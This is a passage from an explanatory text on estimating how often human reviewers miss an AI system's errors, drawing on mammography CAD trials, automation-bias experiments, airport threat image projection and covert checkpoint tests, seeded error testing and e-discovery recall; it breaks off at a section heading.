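*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) modelled software that marks suspicious areas of a mammogram with prompts. The software's designers meant the prompts only to draw attention. The radiologist was supposed to study the X-rays first, check the prompts for anything she had overlooked, and then judge every suspicious feature herself.

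This procedure suggests a simple model, which Strigini and his co-authors called parallel detection. The reader examines a cancer if either she or the software notices it. Let m be the probability that she overlooks the cancer, and c the probability that she examines it but dismisses it as harmless. If all these failures are independent, her overall miss probability is

p × m + c × (1 − p × m).

With p and m at 10% and c at 5%, she would miss about 6% of cancers, compared with 14.5% without the software.

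Strigini and colleagues rejected this model. They expected the reader and the software to miss many of the same cancers, for the same reason that separately written programs fail on the same inputs. They also doubted that a reader's performance without the software would predict her performance with it. Nobody can observe where noticing ends and judging begins, so m and c are hard to measure separately. A reader may also look at the prompts first, or judge a feature differently because the software marked it.

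Their replacement makes no assumption about how the reader works:

overall miss probability = (1 − p) × h + p × q.

The formula weights each of the reader's two miss rates by how often it applies. The reader's overall miss rate is larger than the joint failure probability, p × q, because the reader can also miss a cancer that the software marked.

They illustrated the model with invented but realistic values for two kinds of cancer.

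| Cancers | Share in a trial | Share in practice | p | q | h | Overall miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 60.5% |

For difficult cancers, the calculation is 0.59 × 40% + 0.41 × 90% = 60.5%. Across both kinds of cancer, readers miss an average of 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in practice.

The average q changes even more. Readers also miss 61% of the cancers that the software misses in the trial, but only 46% in practice. The readers and the software are the same in both settings, but difficult cancers make up 59% of the software's misses in the trial and 39% in practice.

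In the model, improving the software helps more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. If the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, readers in practice would still miss 18.7% of all cancers, because a correct prompt makes little difference to them on easy ones. If it instead missed a tenth as many difficult cancers, they would miss 17.1%. Even with perfect software they would miss 16.6%, because they would still overlook some of the cancers it marked. As with the pharmacy's upgraded AI, improving the software on easy cancers would also raise the average q in practice, from 46% to 80%.

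A gap between q and h does not prove that the software's failure caused the reader's. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that even a class of seemingly similar cancers may contain some that are easy for both the software and the reader, and others that are hard for both. To separate the software's influence from this shared difficulty, researchers need to compare readings of the same cancers with and without the software's prompts.

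### Fifty readers and sixty cancers

Researchers at University College London organised a comparison in which 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read 180 cases, of which 60 were cancers. The readers read every case once with software called R2 ImageChecker and once without it, at least a week apart and in random order. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught.

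In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) divided the results by whether the software had marked the cancer. The software had missed 15 of the 60 cancers.

| Readers' miss rate | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software missed (q) | 59.4% (55.8% to 63.0%) | 57.1% (53.4% to 60.7%) |
| Cancers the software marked (h) | 12.4% (11.1% to 13.9%) | 14.0% (12.6% to 15.5%) |
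| All cancers | 24.2% (22.7% to 25.8%) | 24.7% (23.2% to 26.3%) |

The brackets give 95% intervals that treat every reading as independent, which makes them too narrow.

Readers who saw no prompts were four times as likely to miss a cancer if the software had missed it too. The software could not have influenced these readers, so this gap of 43 percentage points reflects that some cancers were harder for both to detect. With prompts, the gap grew only to 47 points. A safety case that used the readers' overall miss rate of 24.2% in place of q would have predicted that the reader and the software would both miss 6% of the cancers, but they both missed about 15%.

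Readers also gained less from the correct prompts than they could have. If they had recalled every woman whose cancer the software marked, and still caught every cancer they caught unaided, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. They missed a correctly marked cancer 279 times. The software produced many false prompts, about two prompts per case in one evaluation, and readers sometimes dismissed a correct prompt as another false one.

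Readers changed many decisions when they used the software, although the average effect was small. On cancers the software had missed, they did worse with it 89 times and better 73 times. On cancers it had marked, they did worse 113 times and better 147 times. Many of these changes may be chance, since people often judge the same film differently on a second reading, but the balance of better and worse differed according to whether the software had marked the cancer.

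Some apparent catches were also lucky. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues examined the readers' written reports and found that about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were for a harmless feature elsewhere in the image. In these cases the reader had missed the cancer, though further tests might still have found it.

### Cancers chosen because the software missed them

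Fifteen cancers were too few to show how readers respond to the software's errors. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The set included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the cases with the software's output. They caught so few cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without the output.

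Readers using the software missed about 61% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 43% for readers without it. Six of the 20 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the figures are about 53% and 38%. The difference was largest for cancers in films with no prompts, where readers missed 67% with the software and 46% without it.

Alberdi and his co-authors suspected that a lack of prompts reassured readers. Most films carried prompts, many of them false, so a film without any seemed likely to be normal. A reader might then have searched it less thoroughly, or decided that a doubtful feature was harmless. Observers of the earlier trial had seen readers use a missing prompt as a reason not to recall a woman, contrary to the software's instructions.

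The experiment does not show how much of the difference the software caused, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the software also missed more of the ten cancers that it had marked correctly, 19% against 10%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the software should have helped on those cancers, so the readers who used it may have been weaker than the others. They knew the software as a sensitive tool, and nobody had told them that it would miss two-thirds of the cancers. Half of the films showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in real screening, and people may search differently when targets are rare.

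A study by Taplin and colleagues, which Alberdi and colleagues cite in their later review, avoids the problem of unequal groups by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software. When the software did not mark a visible cancer, the radiologists were less likely to identify it with the software than without.

### Readers whom the software helped or hindered

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the trial of 50 readers to find whom the software had affected. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's skill, also without the software, as the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of healthy women she recalled. They then used a regression to estimate the software's effect for each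 combination of reader and cancer.

With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most discriminating readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 most difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). These differences amount to about 32 extra catches and 13 extra misses, which have little effect on an average over 3,000 readings.

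The loss among the best readers is the less certain of the two results, because it rests on about 90 readings and the researchers drew the boundaries between groups after looking at the data. Readers who rank highest in one session have usually also been lucky, so they tend to do worse in the next, with or without software. Povyakalo and his co-authors thought this effect had little influence, because a reader's rating was only weakly related to how many cancers she caught.

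If the pattern is real, no single value of q applies to everyone who uses the software. q may differ between a hospital with expert readers and one with less able readers, even if both use the same software, and an average over the two would not be accurate for either.

### Why 3,000 readings are not 3,000 trials

Fifty readers and 60 cancers gave almost 3,000 readings for each condition. But readings of the same film tend to agree, because some cancers are easy for everyone to see. Without the software, 18 of the cancers were caught by all 50 readers, and those 900 catches provide little more evidence about other cancers than 18 catches would.

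Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Let m now be the number of readings per film, σ² the variance of a single result, and ρ the correlation between two readers' results on the same film. The total number of misses on a film has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²,

whereas independent readings would give mσ². Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of readings by the design effect gives the number of independent readings that would be equally informative. Every reading counts in full if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all readers agree on every film, so 50 readings of a film are only as informative as one.

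Two published intervals for the same miss rate allow a rough estimate of ρ. The 2005 analysis, which counted 2,994 separate readings, gave 23.2% to 26.3% for readers without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues averaged over the 60 films and gave 17% to 32%, an interval nearly five times as wide. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is about 4.84², or 23. With 50 readings per film,

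1 + 49ρ = 23.4, and therefore ρ ≈ 0.46.

The 2,994 readings were thus worth about 128 independent ones.

The correction matters most for q, which is estimated from only 15 films. If the same ρ applies to them, their 749 readings provide about as much information as 32 independent readings, and the interval for q with the software widens from 56%–63% to roughly 42%–75%. The interval for h widens to about 7%–20%. The two intervals still do not overlap, so there is still evidence of dependence. Recruiting more readers would hardly narrow the interval for q, because even an unlimited number of them reading those 15 films would provide only as much information as about 33 independent readings, so the researchers would need more cancers that the software missed.

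Comparisons between reading with and without software suffer less, since the same films appear on both sides and much of their difficulty cancels out.

Clustering would weaken a perfect record in the same way. If 50 readers caught all 60 of an AI's errors, an assessor who counted 3,000 independent catches would put q below 0.1%. If ρ were 0.46, she could conclude only that q is below about 2.3%. She also could not estimate ρ from that record, because it would contain no misses to compare. She would have to take ρ from other data or count each error only once, however many people reviewed it.

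### Wrong advice given on purpose

Researchers can isolate the influence of software by inventing its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product. The first ten scores were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

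| Radiologists' experience | Wrong scores when the suggestion was right | Wrong scores when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 19% | 75% |
| Very experienced | 18% | 55% |

The last two columns correspond to h and q, except that they count wrong scores rather than missed cancers. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, so nobody could have predicted from their ordinary records how differently they would handle wrong advice. The experiment cannot provide a value of q for real software, because the experimenters chose how often the advice was wrong and on which films. The reading trial suggests that many of a real AI's errors fall on films that people also find hard.

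Experience seems to protect readers more completely against some false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which carried a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

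Wrong advice can also change a doctor's treatment plan even when the doctor categorizes the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainees received misleading risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right category, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI. A test that recorded only the category would have counted those cases as AI errors that the trainees caught.

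### Interval cancers and the Swedish trial

Reading experiments use films whose diagnosis is already known, but in a working programme researchers have to wait for missed cancers to appear. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within about two years if no further round is due.

The number of interval cancers is only a rough count of the cancers that both the software and the reader missed. It includes cancers that were too small to see at screening or did not yet exist. It also includes cancers that the software marked but the reader dismissed, which only the reader missed. It leaves out slow-growing cancers that both missed but that caused no symptoms before the next screening round. A panel can re-examine the old images to see which cancers were visible, as one did for the London trial, but its members must judge what a reader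 should have seen.

The largest randomised evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI. The AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

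| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women who were not recalled. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that condition.

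Sensitivity improved mainly because screening with AI detected more cancers. The published rates imply about 340 cancers detected by screening with AI and 260 without it, but about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers detected might otherwise have been found at the next round, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity can therefore rise substantially while the number of interval cancers falls only slightly.

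The trial compared two ways of working, which is the comparison a health service needs when choosing between them. It does not give q, because an interval cancer rate, like the count of a safety driver's takeovers, depends on both the AI's errors and the radiologists' misses. The AI also changed how many people read each examination, so the comparison does not isolate its effect on any one reader. Gommers and colleagues' figures do put an upper limit on the joint failures that surfaced during follow-up. Each of those is an interval cancer, so the AI and the radiologists together missed at most 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women, or 1.92 at the upper end of the confidence interval.

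### What the German programme recorded

The German PRAIM study comes closer to measuring q, because its software logged disagreements with the radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and at least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women. After adjustment for differences between the groups, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it.

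The software tagged examinations that looked clearly normal. It also displayed an alert if a radiologist was about to pass an examination that it rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A radiologist had been about to pass each of these cases, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

For q, the relevant cases are those in which the software was wrong and the radiologists might correct it. It tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, and the radiologists nevertheless found 20 cancers among them. The study counted only cancers found at screening, so the number that both missed is unknown. If it is x, then for cancers in examinations tagged as normal

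q = x / (x + 20).

Five such cancers would make q 20%, and 60 would make it 75%. Sixty is plausible because it would be 0.39 per 1,000 tagged examinations, a quarter of the interval cancer rate in the AI group of the Swedish trial.

The log allows a rough test of whether the tag made radiologists less likely to catch the software's errors. The software also assessed the control group's examinations, without showing radiologists the results. It would have tagged 107,164 of them as normal. Radiologists found 25 cancers among these, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 when at least one reader was using the software. If the software missed cancers equally often in both groups, radiologists using it caught its misses only about 55% as often, with a 95% interval from roughly 31% to 100%.

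Reading times fit this explanation. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But tagged examinations are also easier, and radiologists who choose when to use the software may use it for different kinds of cases. With only 45 cancers in total, the comparison justifies investigating whether the tag has an effect but does not prove that it does.

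### A large estimate of q and its dependence on follow-up

The best available data on joint misses come from British archives. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI on the old mammograms of 115,973 women and compared its answers with the original decisions. Two people had read each woman's mammograms, and some cases, mainly those on which the readers disagreed, had received a further review. The researchers had records for the 39 months after the screen, which included the next three-yearly round.

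Screening had detected 876 cancers, and another 336 appeared as interval cancers. The AI identified 91.3% of the first group and 25.0% of the second. It therefore missed about 328 cancers, of which the human readers had missed 252, so q is 77% (95% interval 72% to 81%). Of the 884 cancers that the AI identified, the readers had missed 84, so h is 9.5% (8% to 12%). Each cancer counts only once, so these intervals do not need the correction that the reading trial's intervals needed.

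A q eight times as large as h is strong evidence against independence, and it comes from a modern AI system and teams of readers. Some of the interval cancers may not have been visible, in which case neither the AI nor the readers failed. Even if half of the 252 were invisible, q would still be 62%. The readers never saw the AI's answers, so these figures reflect only shared difficulty. A reader who sees a wrong answer might do better or worse.

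The estimate also depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. The next screening round found 789 more cancers, of which the AI had identified 25.1% on the earlier images. Counting these as misses by the original readers raises q to 92% and h to 26%, although many of the cancers were probably undetectable three years earlier. Counting only screen-detected cancers would make q zero, because the readers caught all of these by definition. According to the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two of the six studies that reported the AI's error rates or accuracy counted only screen-detected cancers. The other four also counted interval cancers over 12 or 24 months.

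## Airport baggage screening and planted threats

Missed cancers are usually discovered eventually, but when an airport screener misses a weapon, the passenger may board without anyone learning what was in the bag. Airports therefore use seeded tests, planting known problems among a reviewer's ordinary cases and counting the misses.

The standard method is threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the system records the answer. If the screener spots the threat, the system displays a message that it was artificial. Many countries require airports to use this method, and screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

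Suppose 60 real weapons a year arrive at one airport's checkpoints. To show with 95% confidence that screeners miss fewer than 0.1% of them, screeners would have to catch 2,995 in a row, which would take about 50 years. Someone would also have to search every bag by hand to find any the screeners missed. If the airport instead plants 60 threats a day, it has 3,000 after 50 days and knows which bags contain them.

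Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of planted threats. Earlier studies had found rates between 80% and 90%. At a miss rate of 12%, screeners would miss about 360 of 3,000 planted threats, giving a 95% interval from 10.8% to 13.2%. This would be a precise estimate of the miss rate for planted threats only.

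Airports also show the same stored threats repeatedly, and some are much harder to spot than others. In part of Riz à Porta and colleagues' sample, the miss rates of individual threats averaged 10% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.13 between two results for the same threat. With the design effect used for mammograms, 300 threats shown ten times each would count as about 1,360 independent cases. If screeners missed none of them, the upper bound on their miss rate would be 0.22%, rather than the 0.1% supported by 3,000 independent cases.

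### Rare targets are missed more often

Planting makes threats more common, and people find common targets more reliably than rare ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The pictures were semi-transparent and overlapped on a noisy background, a little like the contents of an X-rayed bag. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, volunteers also decided much faster that an image contained none.

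A second experiment mixed common and rare targets. Volunteers missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of those in only 1% of images. The common targets did not keep people alert to the rare ones, so adding artificial targets does not simply solve the problem. Wolfe and others repeated the comparison in 2007 with realistic X-rays of bags. Volunteers missed 20% of threats when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% of the bags did.

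Real threats can be much rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, so their miss rate was about nine times as high for the rarer items.

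Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested new US screeners on simulated bags. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and threats were rare in all but the fourth (Hopkin, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*). They detected threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

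*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but they did not consistently become worse at telling targets from other objects. The effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. This can mean that some weak results went unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues thought differences between the studies were a more likely explanation. Few of the studies tested target rates below 1%, where baggage screening and cancer screening take place.

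### Failed replications and attempted remedies

Some experiments have found little or no effect of rarity. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the volunteers caught most of their mistakes, which suggested that they had simply answered too fast. Later experiments with more realistic bags still found high miss rates for rare threats, even when volunteers could correct themselves.

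Feedback explains part of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. They also describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, but only when they received such feedback. Studies of radiologists have given mixed results. Screeners seldom learn whether they were right about a real bag, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect at work.

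*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asking people to pick the object most like a target, whether or not a target was present, greatly reduced the effect. At a checkpoint, this would mean flagging something in every bag. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen object was a target, the effect returned. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

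In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota reduced the effect partly by telling volunteers they had missed more than they really had. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets improves detection. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. Mixing 50 planted images, each containing a T, with 250 ordinary ones and giving feedback only on the planted images improved detection in the ordinary images. Other students then searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they found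 more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that planting drew people's first glances towards shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter, but did not make them inspect more of the image.

A planting programme therefore changes the miss rate it measures. Screeners may get better at spotting the threats in the library without getting better at spotting other threats.

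### Covert tests of checkpoints

Security agencies also plant physical threats. Testers known as red teams pose as passengers and try to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through a checkpoint. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff failed 67 of 70 such tests. Officials confirmed the result to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

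The observed failure rate is 95.7%. The ends of an exact 95% interval are the two failure probabilities that satisfy

P(67 or more failures in 70 tests) = 2.5%, which gives 88.0%, and

P(67 or fewer failures in 70 tests) = 2.5%, which gives 99.1%.

Seventy tests were more than enough to show that the checkpoints performed badly. But even if the checkpoints had passed every test, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 4.2%, so 70 tests would have been too few to show that they performed well.

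The interval assumes that the tests were independent and typical of real attacks. If the testers used one successful trick repeatedly, the interval is too narrow. The result also covers the whole checkpoint, not just the reading of X-rays. Washington Examiner's *TSA missed 95 percent of weapons, explosives in security tests* describes a test in which a tester set off an alarm and the staff who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

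Later tests are harder to interpret because the counts are secret. The Washington Times (2015) reported "disappointing and troubling" results at eight airports, which investigators blamed on technology, procedures and human error. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) explains that the office's 2015 tests covered body scanners, the software that marks suspicious areas on a passenger's body, and the staff who check those areas. A combined failure rate for all three cannot show how often staff miss a threat that the software has missed.

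The same office tested 20 airports in 2017. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported failures in more than half of the tests, and International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites a source who put the rate near 80%. Nobody outside the agency can calculate an interval for the failure rate without the number of tests. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the TSA's own covert tests and concluded in *Aviation Security* that the tests had improved but that more of them should reflect the actual risks.

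### Unrealistic images, familiar threats and watchful screeners

Screeners can recognise some planted images as artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and the ratings implied that 34% of the airport's planted images were unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The unrealistic share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

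Unrealistic images should be easier to catch, so Riz à Porta and colleagues thought the planted hit rate probably overstates the hit rate for real threats. As a rough limit on this error, if screeners caught every unrealistic image, all their misses would fall on the other 66%, and their miss rate on those would be 18% instead of 12%. The planted hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted threats also do better in certification tests.

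A more serious problem is that the library contains only the kinds of threat that someone thought to include. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers learned to spot knives in X-rayed bags. Their improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) instead trained novices to recognise 14 categories of harmless object. The novices could then search simulated bags effectively without having learned what the threats looked like.

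Screeners also know that the system is testing them. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more targets when a camera was filming them, although they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. This effect matters less for threat image projection than for a special test day, because the system plants threats throughout normal work. Screeners who stay alert for artificial threats are also alert when a real one arrives.

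### The transfer factor

All these gaps can be expressed as one number, the transfer factor k:

real q = k × planted q.

The planted miss rate is a form of the comparison miss rate h, so k is q divided by h, and independence means k equals 1. A seeded test measures only the planted miss rate, so a bound on real q also requires an upper bound on k from some other source.

Suppose a pharmacist catches all 3,000 planted dosing errors, which puts her planted miss rate below 0.1%. If the assessor can show that k is at most 4, real q is below 0.4%, but if the assessor can show only that k is at most 50, the bound on real q rises to 5%. As with the bounds on p and q, multiplying two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

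Four is not an extreme value. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's first experiment, making targets rare instead of common raised the miss rate about fourfold. Among readers working without software, the ratio of q to h was about four in the London mammography trial and eight in the British archives. A safety case might have to allow for both rarity and shared difficulty.

The ratio k may be larger at low miss rates than at high ones. In the standard model of detection, the strength of the evidence for a target varies between images, following a bell curve, and a person reports a target when the evidence passes a threshold. A rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to raising the threshold by 0.95 standard deviations. The same change would raise a miss rate of 0.1% to about 1.6%, making k 16 rather than four. This is an extrapolation from a model, but it fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that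 rarity changes people's readiness to report a target more than their ability to see one.

Planting more cases does not solve the problem, because k, the ratio of the real miss rate q to the planted miss rate, can grow as the planted miss rate falls. Suppose that 2% of the AI's errors are of a kind missing from the library of planted cases, and the pharmacist misses half of those. These misses alone make q at least 1%. If the pharmacist misses the AI's other errors at the planted rate, k is about 11 when that rate is 0.1% and about 100 when it is 0.01%.

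Measuring k directly would require real AI errors, and if reviewers caught 748 of them without a miss, that alone would show that q is below 0.4%. A smaller sample can still rule out the worst values. If reviewers caught all of 50 real errors, that would show that q is below 5.8%, regardless of the seeded test's result.

### Searching with an AI's help

An accurate AI makes the cases that matter for q extremely rare. If one bag in 200 contains a threat and the AI marks 95% of threats, only one bag in 4,000 (0.025%) contains a threat that the AI has missed. Most experiments on rare targets have used much higher rates.

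In 2026 experiments by Becker and colleagues and by Dewis and colleagues, people searched without AI advice. In one experiment from *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people watched image sequences in which an AI highlighted people near railway tracks. The AI overlooked someone in some sequences and wrongly highlighted an object, such as a safety vest, in others. But the participants judged the AI rather than searching with its help, so the results do not give a miss rate.

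Earlier work suggests that advice can make people pay less attention to unmarked areas. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) found that relevant cues led people to stop searching sooner. It warns that people may rely too heavily on software marks, especially when the marks appear from the start rather than after a first unaided look. *The message matters* (2024) reports that the wording of the software's advice changes how many rare cancers people detect. A seeded test should therefore show the reviewer exactly what the AI would have shown for that case. Cases where the AI correctly marks the weapon can't be used to estimate q.

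### Planting the AI's own errors

Planted cases are most informative about q when the AI actually got them wrong. Screening programmes can run the AI on old images whose diagnosis is known and keep those it gets wrong, as Alberdi and colleagues did with mammograms. A hospital can run its AI on archived prescriptions, keep the drafts with wrong doses and add them to the pharmacist's daily work. If the pharmacist approves a planted draft, someone must intercept it before it reaches a ward.

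With p at 1%, collecting 3,000 wrong drafts takes about 300,000 archived prescriptions, as many as direct measurement requires, but it takes the pharmacist much less time. The AI can process the archive quickly, and at five minutes a draft the pharmacist spends an extra 250 hours on the planted errors, compared with 25,000 hours to read all 300,000 drafts. However, the correct doses in the archive must be reliable. If earlier pharmacists set them, the archive may contain the same mistakes that the pharmacist under test tends to make.

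Experts can save time by checking only the drafts that a second program flags as suspicious, but this can distort the library. The earlier pharmacist's q of 1% came from missing one in ten subtle errors and no misplaced decimal points. If the program finds 90% of the decimal errors but only 30% of the subtle ones, subtle errors make up 3.6% of the library instead of 10%. Her planted miss rate is then 0.36%, and k is 2.8. An assessor who knew how many errors of each kind the program overlooks could correct for this, but to find out, experts would have to check about 100,000 drafts in full for every 100 subtle errors.

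The hospital can also collect real failures from incident reports and earlier versions of the AI. However, incident reports contain only errors that someone noticed, and an earlier version may have made different mistakes from the current one. The hospital also has to update its library whenever a new version of the AI makes new kinds of error.

The assessor must also decide how often to plant errors. If real errors occur in 1% of drafts and she plants errors in another 1%, the pharmacist has to read 300,000 drafts to see 3,000 planted errors, so the test is no faster than waiting for real ones. Planting in 10% of drafts reduces this to 30,000 drafts, but it also makes errors about eleven times as common, and the pharmacist may catch more of them as a result. The hospital can keep error rates the same in the test and in routine work by continuing to plant at the same rate for as long as it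 relies on the result. Becker and colleagues' evidence suggests that the library would also have to keep covering the kinds of error that the AI makes.

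## Litigation document review and sampling of discarded documents

In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. A large company may hold millions of emails that might qualify, far more than its lawyers can read. The lawyers therefore use software to select which documents they see, and nobody reads most of the others. A legal team can look for real misses by reading a random sample of the discarded documents, whereas airports plant artificial threats to learn about missed ones.

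Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe the most effective method they know for finding documents for lawyers to review. The lawyers give the software at least one relevant document, and it ranks the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. They read some of the top-ranked documents and mark each as relevant or not, and the software uses their answers to rank the remainder again. They repeat this until the top-ranked unread documents are rarely relevant and add nothing new.

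A relevant document that the software ranks too low never reaches a lawyer, so the conditional miss probability q is 100% unless a lawyer finds the document another way. The discarded documents therefore contain every joint miss, along with the relevant documents that a lawyer read and wrongly rejected.

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. If the software finds 85% of them and the lawyers recognise 85% of those, overall recall is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Many teams also filter the collection by keyword first, and a filter that passes 85% of the relevant documents would reduce recall to 61%. Multiplying separately measured rates understates recall if the lawyers would have rejected the same documents that the software dropped, because the two sets of misses overlap. Shared difficulty therefore makes recall higher than the multiplied rates suggest, whereas it makes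 two separate safeguards less effective in combination.

Lawyers' impressions of their recall (the share of relevant documents they have found) are unreliable. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results gave no sign of how many relevant documents they had missed.

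### The elusion test

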